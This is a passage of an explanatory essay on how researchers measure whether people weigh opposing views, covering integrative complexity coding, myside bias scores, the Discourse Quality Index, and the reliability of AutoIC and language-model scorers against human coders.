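The score also doesn't depend on whether the writer is right. Mara's paragraph would still be a 7 if no shoppers in her city switched to the buses. The example passages that Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock chose aren't obviously wise. Their example of a 5 is a politician's promise that acting on global warming will be good for both jobs and the environment. Their example of a 7 praises a party discussion for helping members to understand "the economic laws of socialism". They describe complexity as normatively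 neutral and point out that the Americans who demanded an end to slavery whatever the cost were, by this measure, less complex than the moderates who wanted to preserve the Union. Whether complex thinkers tend to make more accurate judgments is a separate question.

### Two ways to be complex

Differentiation can be dialectical complexity, where a writer sees merit in opposing views, or elaborative complexity, where a writer develops a single view in several distinct ways. *Politicized climate change communication* (Repke, 2015) gives an example of each. Saying that Brussels sprouts taste great but have an unpleasant texture is dialectical, while saying that kale is a good snack because it is nutritious and easy to prepare is elaborative.

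Coders who use this distinction, which Conway and colleagues introduced in 2008, give each passage three scores from 1 to 7: the usual overall score, one for dialectical complexity and one for elaborative complexity. At least one of the last two must equal the overall score. Mara's original paragraph would get 3 overall, 3 for dialectical complexity and probably 1 for elaborative complexity, since she doesn't develop any of her reasons. She could also have written:

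> Closing the centre to private cars would help children in two different ways. Those with asthma would breathe more easily on the way to school. Children would also learn to look after themselves because their parents would let them walk there alone, and that would be worth having even if the air were already clean.

This paragraph also scores 3 overall, but for the opposite reason. Its elaborative score is 3 because it distinguishes a benefit to health from a benefit to independence, and its dialectical score is 1 because it contains nothing against closure. The overall scores alone don't show this difference between the two paragraphs.

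One of the guidelines' practice paragraphs is harder to accept as a 3. The speaker condemns Israeli opinion, says that trying to change it is hopeless, and ends by calling the situation "hopeless" and "highly explosive". The guidelines say that the passage epitomises a score of 1 until the last sentence, but that those two descriptions count as differentiated opinions of the situation and raise the score to 3. Repke lists the passage as a clear case of elaborative complexity. A researcher who took this 3 to mean that the speaker saw some merit in the other side would be wrong.

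Dialectical and elaborative complexity can also move in opposite directions. The University of Maryland white paper describes a study of terrorist groups' public statements in which both rose until about two months before an attack. A month before the attack, dialectical complexity had dropped while elaborative complexity was rising. An overall score could easily fail to show this change.

Repke looked for a similar contrast in American news coverage of climate change. Repke expected articles on Fox's website to score higher on dialectical complexity, because they would give more room to people who disputed the scientific consensus, and articles on MSNBC's to score higher on elaborative complexity, because they would explain the consensus in more detail. Six coders scored 147 paragraphs from 30 articles. Fox averaged 1.48 for dialectical complexity and 1.55 for elaborative complexity, while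 MSNBC averaged 1.39 and 1.64. These differences are in the predicted direction, but they are small and not statistically significant, so they are very weak evidence about the two outlets. The two averages add up to 3.03 for each outlet, which shows how a combined figure could hide a real contrast.

Scoring the two kinds separately is harder for coders. In Repke's study, alpha, a measure of how consistent several coders are, was .82 for overall complexity, .78 for dialectical complexity and .73 for elaborative complexity. These figures may be slightly too high, because Repke first replaced any score more than two points from the coders' average with the paragraph's mean.

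It isn't surprising that elaborative complexity came last, because a list is hard to tell apart from a set of differentiated reasons. The island paragraph gets no credit for its list, but the manual gives a 3 to a sentence saying that handcrafted furniture is expensive partly because skilled artisans are rare and partly because most people lack the taste to appreciate it. Under the guidelines, items usually count as separate dimensions if the writer has made them distinct enough or elaborated on them enough. Mara's "The air would be cleaner" and "Buses would run on time" probably fail that test, though a generous coder might disagree.

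The dialectical score is much more useful than the overall score for judging whether a person has taken the other side seriously, which seems to justify the extra disagreement between coders.

### How complexity differs from argument repertoire

Two more residents of Mara's city answer the survey. Ruth writes:

> The council must close the city centre to private cars. The air would be cleaner, the streets would be quieter, children could cross safely, buses would run on time and the city would emit less carbon. Opponents claim that shops would lose customers, that disabled people couldn't get in and that deliveries would be late. All of that is nonsense.

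Olek writes:

> I would close the city centre to private cars. The drivers who put children in danger are also the shops' customers, so we can't protect the children without costing the shops some trade. That's a real loss, but I would accept it.

| | Own-side reasons | Opposite-side reasons | Argument repertoire | Integrative complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Tomas | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
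| Ruth | 5 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Olek | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Ruth has four times Olek's repertoire but the lowest possible complexity score. She earns three points for opposing reasons because naming them is enough to be counted. To score higher on complexity, she would have to grant that at least one of them has some force, but she dismisses them all. Olek mentions only one consideration on each side but explains how they conflict. Mara and Tomas have equal repertoires but different complexity scores.

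The count and the complexity score measure different things, so neither corrects the other's errors. Ruth's count correctly shows that she has heard the main objections, which would be useful to know before a public debate. Her complexity score shows that she gives them no weight, at least in this answer. Olek may know just as many objections and have chosen to write only about the one that bothered him.

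The best question for one measure can distort the other, so one set of answers may not work for both scores. The argument repertoire procedure asks people first for their own reasons and then for other people's. With a separate box for each side, Olek might have written about the children in one and the shops in the other without explaining how they were connected. Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock warn researchers to make sure that a question's format doesn't raise or lower complexity. A single open question is better for scoring complexity, though it will miss opposing reasons that people know but don't think to mention.

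## How do researchers tell whether someone has considered the opposing view?

Ruth named three objections to closing the city centre and called them all nonsense. Whether she has considered the opposing view depends on what we mean by considering it. She has mentioned some opposing reasons, but she hasn't stated them as the people who hold them would. A shop owner might explain that customers come by car because they buy things too heavy to carry onto a bus, which is a more specific worry than Ruth's "shops would lose customers". She hasn't answered the objections either, since calling them nonsense gives no reason to reject them. She also gives no sign that they have changed her mind or made her less sure.

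A person can answer a distorted version of an objection well, or lose confidence after hearing an objection they couldn't repeat accurately. No single measure captures all four achievements.

| Measure | Mentioning an opposing reason | Stating it as its holders would | Answering it | Letting it change one's view or confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite-side count in argument repertoire | Yes | No | No | No |
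| Myside bias score | Partly | No | No | No |
| Dialectical complexity | Only if the writer grants it some force | No | Partly | No |
| Respect for counterarguments, in the Discourse Quality Index | Yes | No | Barely | No |
| Ideological Turing test | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Position and confidence, before and after | No | No | No | Yes |

### The myside bias score

Myside bias is the tendency to find, judge and produce reasons in ways that favour one's existing view. The simplest measure of it is the absolute difference between the numbers of reasons a person gives for and against a position. Someone who gives five reasons for and none against scores 5, while someone who gives one reason for and none against scores 1 and looks much less biased, although both have given only one side. A person who writes nothing scores 0, the least biased score possible.

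An alternative is the proportion of a person's reasons that go against their own view.

| | Reasons for | Reasons against | Myside bias score | Proportion against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasons, one side | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0% |
| One reason, one side | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Mara | 3 | 1 | 2 | 25% |
| Ruth | 5 | 3 | 2 | 38% |
| Olek | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Blank answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The proportion is the same for the two one-sided people, as it should be. But it is unstable when people give few reasons. If Olek had added that the air would be cleaner, his proportion would have dropped from 50% to 33%, although he would have taken the shops just as seriously.

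The problem with the difference score also appears in real data. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to imagine sitting on a city council. A company that had contaminated the local water was offering to deal with the damage if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents and write an essay explaining whether they would accept the offer. Most could use a chatbot for some or all of that time.

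The published averages are enough to work out how many arguments people gave, on average, for the side they neglected. If someone gives *n* arguments in total and one side has *d* more than the other, the smaller side has (*n* − *d*)/2 arguments. The same formula works for averages.

| Time, and when people had the chatbot | Arguments | Myside bias score | Arguments on the neglected side |
|---|---|---|---|
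| 10 minutes, at the start | 3.72 | 3.13 | 0.30 |
| 10 minutes, at the end | 2.58 | 2.03 | 0.28 |
| 30 minutes, never | 5.12 | 4.41 | 0.36 |
| 30 minutes, at the end | 5.25 | 3.42 | 0.92 |

Among people with 10 minutes, those who got the chatbot at the end scored 1.10 points lower than those who got it at the start. They gave no more arguments on the neglected side, only fewer on the other, so Zhi and colleagues don't count this as a reduction in bias. Among people with 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot at the end scored 0.99 points lower than those who never had it, and they did give more arguments on the neglected side. The two differences are almost the same size, so a reader who saw only the scores couldn't tell which one came with more arguments on the neglected side.

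The absolute difference also doesn't show which side a person neglected. Ban, Mahmud and Osman (2026), in *Reading Conflicting Socio-Scientific Issue Texts*, avoided this by recording each student's position on genetically modified food in advance. They subtracted the number of arguments against that position from the number for it, so a student who argued mostly for the other side would get a negative score.

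Even with a signed score, equal numbers of reasons on each side count as the ideal, which isn't always reasonable. If nearly all the good arguments are on one side, a person who gives three reasons for each has probably had to include some bad ones.

### How one-sided are people, and which people?

Researchers began counting arguments in this way in the 1980s. The psychologist David Perkins asked people about public questions, such as whether a deposit on bottles would reduce litter, and found that most gave more arguments for their own side than for the other. He also compared students near the beginning and end of high school, college and graduate school, and found that those years of schooling made little difference to how well they reasoned about such questions. In later work with Michael Farady and Barbara Bushey, people with higher intelligence scores gave more arguments for their own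 side but no more for the other side. More intelligent people could therefore look more biased on a difference score just because they had more to say.

In 2003 Maggie Toplak and Keith Stanovich asked 112 undergraduates to give arguments both for and against their own position on three issues. The students still gave more arguments for their own position on every issue. This bias was lower among students in later years of university, even after the researchers adjusted for age and cognitive ability, while cognitive ability made no difference. This looks more encouraging than Perkins's result, but Toplak and Stanovich compared students in different years instead of following the same students over time, so perhaps the more one-sided students had dropped out.

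Students who were very one-sided on one issue were no more likely than others to be one-sided on another. If that holds generally, researchers need to test a person on several topics to judge how one-sided that person tends to be.

### Actively open-minded thinking

The psychologist Jonathan Baron coined the term "actively open-minded thinking" for a way of thinking he considered good on any topic. People who think this way look for alternatives to the conclusion they favour and for evidence against it, judge that evidence fairly, and are only as confident as their search justifies. A coder can look for signs of each in a text. Mara would get credit only for giving a reason against closure, because she doesn't consider any alternative, such as closing the centre only at weekends, or say how sure she is.

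People who have considered many objections may still score low on such a scheme because they believe a strong argument leaves objections out. In a study published in 1995, Baron had students list arguments about abortion and judge lists that other students had supposedly written. Many rated one-sided lists higher than balanced ones, even when the one-sided list opposed their own view.

Most researchers use questionnaires instead of coding. In *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, Stanovich and Toplak (2023) review 25 years of work on their questionnaire, in which people rate their agreement with statements like "People should always take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs". Such items are easy to administer, but people interpret them differently. Stanovich and Toplak suspect that religious respondents take "beliefs" to mean their faith, while secular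 respondents think of something they would give up more easily. When other researchers replaced "belief" with "opinion", the correlation between the questionnaire and religious belief shrank from −.42 to −.20.

The questionnaire predicts how well people do on many tests of rational thinking, and high scorers are less likely to believe in superstitions and conspiracy theories. But it doesn't predict who avoids myside bias. Stanovich and Toplak call this a paradox, because avoiding myside bias is close to what the questionnaire is meant to measure. Researchers therefore can't use people's agreement with open-minded statements as a substitute for looking at how they treat the other side.

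### Could you pass for an opponent?

In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a test of whether people understand the views they reject. He called it the ideological Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether it could pass for a human in conversation. In Caplan's version, a person answers questions as if they held the opposing view, and judges try to tell these answers from those of people who hold it.

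Ruth, for example, could write the best case she can against closing the centre. Twenty opponents of closure would each read it next to a statement by a real opponent and say which one Ruth wrote. If they were guessing, about ten would be right. If eighteen were right, Ruth probably hasn't understood how her opponents see the matter, even though she can list their objections.

Brand and colleagues, who used the test in a British study to judge the strength of people's arguments, had judges rate how far they agreed with a statement instead of guessing whether the writer was faking. The two versions can give different results. Judges looking for a fake may catch Ruth because she uses the wrong slang, even if she understands the view, while judges rating their agreement may pass a bland statement that nobody on their side would bother to make. Both versions also depend on who the judges are,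 because a shop owner and a disabled driver may oppose closure for different reasons and expect different things from someone who speaks for them.

Passing the test shows that a person can state the opposing case well, but a lawyer or skilled debater could do that without giving the case any weight.

### The Discourse Quality Index

Researchers can also look at how people respond to objections during a discussion. Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring Political Deliberation*, designed the Discourse Quality Index for parliamentary debates. They based it on the work of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept its consequences, and that people should identify valid norms by exchanging reasons. Coders score each speech that contains a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or shouldn't be done.

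| Dimension | Codes |
|---|---|
| Participation | 0 if the speaker complains of an interruption or a formal decision cuts them off; 1 otherwise |
| Level of justification | 0 for no reason; 1 for a reason with no clear link to the demand; 2 for one complete justification; 3 for two or more |
| Content of justification | 0 for the interests of particular groups; 1 for neither these nor the common good; 2a for the greatest good of the greatest number; 2b for helping the least advantaged |
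| Respect for groups | 0 if the speaker makes only negative remarks about the people a policy would help; 1 if there are no explicit remarks either way; 2 for at least one positive remark |
| Respect for demands | The same codes, applied to other people's proposals |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0 if the speaker ignores them; 1 for a negative remark; 2 for a neutral acknowledgement; 3 for a positive remark |
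| Constructive politics | 0 for holding to one's position; 1 for a compromise that belongs to a different debate; 2 for a compromise on the matter under debate |

If our residents had spoken at a council meeting, Ruth would score 1 on respect for counterarguments because she calls them nonsense. Mara would score 2 for mentioning the shops without comment, and Olek would score 3 for calling their lost trade "a real loss". That order seems right, but the scores depend mostly on tone. Steenbergen and colleagues illustrate them with a 1998 debate on women's issues in the British House of Commons. One speaker scored 2 for replying "I hear what the hon. Lady says". The minister who opened the debate scored 3 for telling an opponent that she "raises an important issue", but ministers often say this before moving on to another point.

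Answering an objection can lower a speaker's score. One negative remark about a counterargument lowers the score to 1 unless the speaker also says something positive about it. Under a literal reading of this rule, a careful demonstration that an objection is mistaken would score lower than "I hear what you say". Adding "that's a fair point" at the beginning of the demonstration would raise its score to 3.

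Coders also find it hard to agree on whether there is a counterargument to respect. Two of the index's designers independently coded the 56 relevant speeches in the debate, and they agreed on this dimension for 50 of them, or 89%. Cohen's kappa was only 0.56, the lowest for any dimension, because most of the agreement came from 46 speeches where both coders decided that the dimension didn't apply. In the other ten, at least one coder saw a counterargument, and they gave the same code in only four.

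Steenbergen and colleagues leave the dimension uncoded for speeches without a counterargument. Li and colleagues, who adapted the index for online chat, had their language model give a 0 to any relevant message that didn't mention a counterargument, whether or not anyone had raised one. In their study, groups whose members all started on the same side scored lower overall. Some of that gap may come from this scoring rule, because people who agree have fewer counterarguments to mention.

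Li and colleagues also replaced participation, which matters less in a chat where nobody can interrupt, with a code for whether people respond to one another. They took this code from Stromer-Galley's *Measuring Deliberation's Content* (2007), which treats disagreement and engagement as separate elements of deliberation. The separation is useful because a person can disagree with everyone in a group without responding to anything the others have said.

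Researchers usually add scores on several dimensions into one index, so a speaker can make up for ignoring the other side by giving more reasons for their own. Steenbergen and colleagues left respect for demands out of the total because it was negatively correlated with the other dimensions in the nine Commons speeches that had codes for all the dimensions being compared. They also left out sincerity, which Habermas considers essential, because coders can't observe it. According to Bächtiger and Lindell, researchers have not established what score counts as high or low quality. The index is therefore better for comparing discussions than for deciding whether a particular one was good enough.

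### Did the objection make any difference?

To find out whether an objection has changed someone's view, researchers have to ask about that view before and after the person encounters the objection. They also need a comparison group, because people's answers vary for no obvious reason. Li and colleagues asked participants to rate a policy on a seven-point scale, then asked again after a seven-minute activity. Of those who spent the time watching an irrelevant video, 17.4% gave a different rating the second time, and 6.4% moved between supporting, opposing and being neutral.

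Researchers also need to interpret the direction of a change carefully. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) separates people who move from a moderate position to an extreme one from people who start out neutral and become moderate. Both groups end up further from the middle, but those who started out neutral may only have worked out what they think. People occasionally became more extreme after reading mixed evidence.

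A lack of change is just as ambiguous. Olek might think hard about the shops and conclude, correctly, that closure is still worth it. But if he had considered the matter properly, we might expect him to be a little less certain than before, so it helps to ask about his confidence as well as his position.

Some researchers have tried to observe people as they consider the other side. Ban and colleagues had 57 Chinese college students wear eye-tracking glasses while reading a page with one passage for genetically modified food and one against. The students spent more time on the passage they agreed with and returned to it more often. But in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spend longer on arguments that contradict their beliefs. They use the extra time to look for ways to refute those arguments, then judge them weaker. People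 may behave differently when reading freely than when asked to evaluate an argument. In either case, time spent on the other side is poor evidence of openness to it.

### Telling people to consider the opposite

Telling people to consider the other side might help if they often fail to do so. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested this on biased assimilation, the tendency to judge evidence more favourably when it supports what one already believes. This bias can be large. In *I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2014), people who believed that violent video games are harmful rated the quality of a study that found harmful effects 4.71 on average, and one that didn't 3.21. Sceptics rated the same two studies 3.36 and 4.15, respectively.

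Lord and colleagues ran two experiments with 150 participants. In one, people with firm views on capital punishment read about research on whether it deters murder. The researchers told some of them to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The other experiment was about how people test their impressions of someone's personality, for example by choosing questions that would tend to confirm that the person is outgoing. The researchers again told some participants to consider the opposite. They also tried giving people materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious, without telling them to consider it.

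In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the instruction to be fair. This is good evidence that the benefit didn't come only from participants trying to please the researchers, because the instruction to be fair made it more obvious what the researchers wanted. That instruction probably helped less because most people already think they are being fair, so it gives them nothing new to do. Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, suggest that considering the opposite works by making people less certain and less reliant on how easily they can imagine an outcome.

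Later results are more mixed. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* (2024) tested the technique on anchoring, where an initial figure pulls later judgments towards it. Among participants who had seen a high anchor, those who considered the opposite rated a supplier's costs at 5.75 on average, compared with 6.21 for the rest. The difference is small, about a third of a standard deviation, and significant only on a one-sided test. The two groups' ratings of the supplier's service didn't differ significantly.

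In *What happened and what proves you wrong?* (2026), 293 people judged whether an innocent suspect was guilty. Encouraging them to falsify their beliefs, to focus on the evidence instead of the suspect, or to do both didn't make their judgments more accurate. Nearly all of them passed the attention checks, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the result. The instructions may have been too brief to overcome the bias, or may have added mental effort to an already difficult task. They were also less specific than asking people whether they would have trusted the same study if it had found the opposite, which tells them exactly what to imagine.

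Counting reasons afterwards isn't a reliable way to tell whether an instruction to consider the opposing view works. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (2023) compared ways of getting people to give up a belief after they learned that the study behind it was invented. One group had to write at least three arguments for the opposite hypothesis, and another received three such arguments to think about. Anyone in the first group who followed the instructions would have a count of at least three opposing reasons, even if they believed the invented study's finding as firmly as before.

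## Can software and language models do the scoring?

Trained coders need up to two weeks to learn the complexity scale, and they then read one passage at a time. In 2007, Thoemmes and Conway scored 679 paragraphs of American presidents' State of the Union speeches by hand, less than 4% of the material. *Finding uncommon ground*, a study of posts on extremist online forums, describes hand coding as the most accurate way to score complexity but uses a program because hand coding takes so long.

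A program that replaces coders has to reproduce their judgments, some of which are hard to make from the wording alone. To count Mara's reasons, it must recognise that "there would be less pollution" repeats her point about cleaner air. To score Ruth's complexity, it must recognise that she lists three objections only to dismiss them. It must also recognise that Olek connects two considerations, even though he uses none of the usual connecting phrases.

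### Scoring complexity from words and phrases

The best-known program for scoring integrative complexity is AutoIC, released in 2014. *Validating Automated Integrative Complexity* (Conway, Conway and Houck, 2020) describes how it was built. Expert scorers collected words and phrases that tend to go with complex or simple language, and their synonyms. The developers adjusted the program on passages that experts had scored, then tested it on new ones. It now has over 3,500 root words and phrases in 13 categories.

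AutoIC divides a document into paragraphs of equal size and starts each one at 1. It adds points for the phrases it finds, and more points for phrases that rarely appear without complexity. For example, "on the other hand" adds 2. Differentiation phrases can't raise a paragraph above 3, however many there are. A higher score requires a phrase from one of the integration lists, such as "proportional to" or "integrated with".

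The clearer version of Mara's answer contains "on the other hand", so it would get the 3 it deserves. But Ruth would also get a 3 if she wrote "On the other hand, opponents say that shops would lose customers, which is nonsense", though a human coder would still give her a 1. Olek deserves a 5, but he can't get above 3 unless something he wrote happens to be on an integration list.

Across nine early studies, AutoIC's scores correlated with experts' scores at .82 for whole documents but only .46 for single paragraphs, which means they accounted for about a fifth of the variation in experts' paragraph scores. The paragraph correlation was .41 for passages the developers hadn't used to build the program, and between .46 and .53 in later studies.

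AutoIC matches experts more closely on whole documents than on single paragraphs because averaging cancels out some of its errors. Suppose differences between documents account for 30% of the variation in experts' paragraph scores, each document has 20 paragraphs, and the program's errors are independent. A correlation of .46 for paragraphs then becomes about .80 for documents. AutoIC is therefore much better for comparing speeches than for scoring one survey answer. But averaging doesn't remove errors that all go in the same direction. If one group of writers uses "on the other hand" out of habit, the group's average score will be too high however much its members write.

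Some researchers have used a general word-counting program, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, as a substitute. It sorts words into categories and produces a score for analytic or complex thinking, which several articles have treated as a direct measure of integrative complexity. Conway and colleagues report that this score correlates with experts' scores at only .14, so it accounts for about 2% of their variation. Findings based on it therefore provide almost no information about integrative complexity.

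### Tests of AutoIC

Conway and colleagues ran five further tests, two of them deliberately easy. AutoIC gave fourteen classic works of philosophy an average score of 2.60, compared with 2.10 for State of the Union speeches and 1.96 for more than 37,000 essays by members of the public. It also scored extracts from the philosophers higher than Donald Trump's remarks in the three 2016 presidential debates in all 153 comparisons.

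A rival program from *The Language of Dialogue Is Complex* (2019), which uses syntax as well as vocabulary, succeeded in only 51 of the 153 comparisons. That count may understate its ability, because the program assigns whole numbers and gave all 51 philosophy extracts a 3. Its successes must therefore all come from the one debate, out of three, that it scored below 3. The program had also done better than earlier ones on the official test for human scorers, so these results don't settle which program is better.

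Passing an easy test is weak evidence that a program can score integrative complexity. Kant's books and a televised debate also differ in vocabulary, sentence length and preparation time, and a program that measured only one of these might pass.

The other three tests repeated studies that coders had scored by hand. In counselling sessions for smokers, coders had found lower complexity when the client went on to quit, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. With AutoIC, the difference was 0.77 on the same 1,100 paragraphs and 0.39 on all 6,906. Presidents' complexity scores also fell during their first term, but by 0.06 standard deviations with AutoIC instead of 0.33 with hand scoring. Conservative public figures scored lower than liberal ones with both methods, but the correlation was −.12 with AutoIC and −.37 with hand scoring. A noisier measure would produce smaller effects like these,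 so two groups may differ in complexity even when their AutoIC scores do not.

Thoemmes and Conway had found that complexity changed differently over time in presidents who won re-election than in those who lost, but this result didn't replicate at all with AutoIC. Conway and colleagues suggest that the program may miss a nuance that coders notice, or that the coders' small sample of paragraphs may have produced a misleading result, but they can't tell which.

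### The dispute over AutoIC

Tetlock and Suedfeld, who helped develop hand scoring, had already raised this problem when AutoIC appeared. In *Integrative Complexity Coding Raises Integratively Complex Issues* (Tetlock, Metz and colleagues, 2014), they asked how anyone could decide whether the coder or the program was wrong when the two disagreed. They also asked whether later programs could reduce overestimates and underestimates at the same time. For example, if the developers added "could lose" to the differentiation lists, AutoIC would recognize Mara's concession about the shops, but it would also raise the score of someone who wrote that only a fool thinks the shops could lose customers.

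Tetlock and colleagues wanted sharper definitions of the different types of differentiation and integration, and clearer rules for taking context into account. AutoIC does score dialectical and elaborative complexity separately. According to *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026), it looks for markers like "however" to score dialectical complexity and "in addition" to score elaborative complexity.

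The developers accepted that automation was at an early stage. By 2020 they had responded by collecting several kinds of evidence: agreement with experts, differences between groups that ought to differ, and replications of earlier findings. I think this is a good response for people who want to compare large bodies of text. It doesn't settle who is right about a particular passage, and the objection about context still stands, because you can't use a list of phrases to distinguish a "however" that introduces a concession from one that introduces a put-down.

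### Language models as coders

A language model can use context. Researchers give it the scoring rules in ordinary words, along with the text, and ask for a score. Karvetski and colleagues had GPT-4o look for sixty reasoning patterns in 55,463 explanations written by forecasters and rate each pattern 0, 1 or 2. This cost about $400.

The most direct recent test on integrative complexity is in Madl and Cook-Greuter (2026), *Automated scoring of adult ego development from sentence completions*. They had a language model write small programs that measure features such as sentence structure and connecting words, then kept the most useful ones and fitted a formula that combines them to predict human complexity scores. They measured agreement with the human scores using the intraclass correlation, which, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls if one scorer is consistently more generous. Agreement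 was at least .73 both for 155 expert-scored paragraphs from the University of British Columbia's training materials and for 2,344 online comments.

These figures are much better than AutoIC's for single paragraphs. Madl and Cook-Greuter tested the formula on passages they hadn't used to fit it, but all the passages came from the same two collections, so it might do worse on a different kind of text. The formula also still works from features of the language, so it may have the same trouble with Ruth.

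Giving a model the scoring manual may not be enough for it to score accurately. Madl and Cook-Greuter gave GPT-4o and o3 the full manual for ego development, a measure of how maturely adults make sense of their experience. The models matched the expert's rating in only 40% to 45% of cases, while trained scorers reach about 85%. Both models are old and the prompt was very bare, so this isn't strong evidence about what current models can do.

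A language model's scores can depend heavily on the prompt. In *LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning*, GPT-4o scored school students' written evaluations of scientific evidence. With a detailed rubric, scored examples and repeated scoring, its kappa with human coders was between .73 and .75. When the researchers stripped the context from the prompt and removed human oversight, kappa fell to −.05, which is no better than chance. When Karvetski and colleagues asked GPT-4o about one pattern at a time instead of all sixty together, only 60% of its scores stayed the same. An agreement figure therefore applies to a particular model, prompt and procedure, and researchers who change any of these need to measure agreement again.

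Language models can do well at scoring concepts close to those in this field. Stavropoulos, Crone and Grossmann (2024), in *Shadows of wisdom*, had models look for perspective-taking, open-mindedness and the search for a compromise in 347 adults' accounts of a conflict at work. The median kappa with expert coders was .80 across the best models, although the best of them did less well on intellectual humility. Published figures may be somewhat too high, however, since *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) found that some studies reported only their best result.

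### Counting arguments and scoring discussions

Zhi and colleagues used a model to count arguments in essays about the contaminated water supply. They gave it a list of every valid argument that the documents supported and asked which ones each essay contained. One of the authors checked the essays of 100 participants. The intraclass correlations for the counts ranged from .70 to .82. For individual arguments, the model and the author agreed 94.7% of the time, with a mean kappa of .76.

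Those two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 78% agreement, because most essays leave out most of the arguments. The agreement is still good, but matching an essay to a fixed list is easier than counting argument repertoire in an open survey, where the coder has to decide what counts as a relevant reason and whether two reasons are distinct.

Behrendt and colleagues introduced AQuA in 2024 as an automated version of the Discourse Quality Index for scoring discussions. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) describes it as an ensemble of adapter models trained on human coding. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters trained for one task while the rest of the language model stays unchanged. Because AQuA learns from coded examples instead of following written rules, it is less sensitive to wording than a prompted model. However, it may also learn the coders'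 habits and depend on the kind of discussion they coded.

Li and colleagues prompted Google's Gemma model to score their group discussions. To check Gemma's scores, they had three crowd workers score each of 108 messages and compared the workers' consensus with the model's scores. They also had a second Google model, Gemini, score all the messages. The table gives Li and colleagues' intraclass correlations for single messages.

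| | Gemma and people | Gemma and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Level of justification | .67 | .81 |
| Respect for counterarguments | .43 | .77 |
| Constructive politics | .59 | .77 |
| Respect for groups | .04 | .29 |
| Total score | .61 | .76 |

The figure of .04 for respect for groups overstates how much Gemma and the workers disagreed. They gave the same code 73% of the time, but most messages got a single code, which left little variation to correlate. The result for respect for counterarguments is more worrying, because that dimension comes closest to measuring whether someone has considered the other side. The two models agreed with each other on it far more than Gemma agreed with people.

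The crowd workers may have been the problem. They weren't trained coders, and all three agreed only 84% of the time on whether a message was even relevant. But the two models may also share errors that people don't make. We can't tell from the agreement figures which explanation is right.

Agreement between Gemma and Gemini was higher for whole groups, with an intraclass correlation of .79. This is the more relevant figure for agreement between the models because Li and colleagues mainly compared groups. People checked only three messages per group, so there is no group-level figure for agreement between the models and people.

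### Text that people wrote with AI

Most of these figures come from text that people wrote themselves, and a scorer that works on such text may fail on text written with an AI system's help. Suppose that when people write without help, 80 of every 100 paragraphs containing "on the other hand" concede something to the other side. A scorer that relies on the phrase will usually be right. If people then write with a chatbot that routinely adds the phrase, and only 50 of every 100 such paragraphs concede anything, the scorer will be wrong about half of them, even though its published agreement figure hasn't changed.

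Errors like this can look like an effect of the AI. If an automated scorer is accurate on unaided essays but 0.4 points too generous to assisted ones, the assisted group will appear to have improved by 0.4 points. The scores could still correlate well with human scores within each group. To detect the problem, researchers need people to score samples from both groups without knowing which is which, so that they can compare the automated scorer's average error in each group.

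Zhi and colleagues also had their model identify arguments in the chatbot's own replies. The model agreed with the human coder slightly more on these replies than on the essays, with a mean kappa of .81, which is somewhat reassuring. But polished writing probably causes fewer errors when a model checks for listed arguments than when it judges structure or respect.

In Li and colleagues' study, Gemma was also the chatbot that helped people reflect before the discussion. If people picked up its phrasing, Gemma may have given them higher scores for wording that resembled its own. The risk would be greater if Gemma had helped write the messages. The scores from Gemini are a partial check, although both models come from the same company.

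Flechtner's more basic objection is that discourse scores capture how participants talk and not whether they reason together. In 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI agents, the discourse was comparable in quality to human deliberation. But the agents made only small gains on the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures how closely a group's agreement on considerations matches its agreement on preferences. Better agreement with human coders wouldn't solve this, because the coders score the same features of the talk.

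### Why two models can agree and both be wrong

Researchers sometimes check one model against another, which is cheaper than hiring coders. This works well only if the models make different errors. Suppose two models score a set of essays, and half of what their scores have in common reflects the quality of the reasoning, while the other half reflects unrelated polish. Two models that are just as accurate individually but make independent errors would agree less often, but their agreement beyond chance would reflect only the quality of the reasoning.

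| | Correlation between two models | One model with true quality | Average of five such models with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared errors | .91 | .67 | .70 |
| Independent errors | .45 | .67 | .90 |

The models that agree more with each other are no more accurate, and adding more of them barely helps, so a researcher who chose a panel for its high agreement would choose the worse panel.

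In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) looked for shared errors of this kind. Three models from different companies, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, made 105,600 evaluations of texts that 32 other models had written for 100 tasks. The three scorers ranked the 32 models almost identically, with a correlation of .99, but their scores for individual texts correlated at only .72.

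One text was a pitch to investors for a tutoring company in China. All three models scored it above 9 out of 10, and their comments praised its formatting and confident projections. None of the comments mentioned that China had banned this kind of for-profit tutoring in 2021. When Song and colleagues made the models set out relevant knowledge before scoring, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT's to 3.7, while Gemini still gave 9.9.

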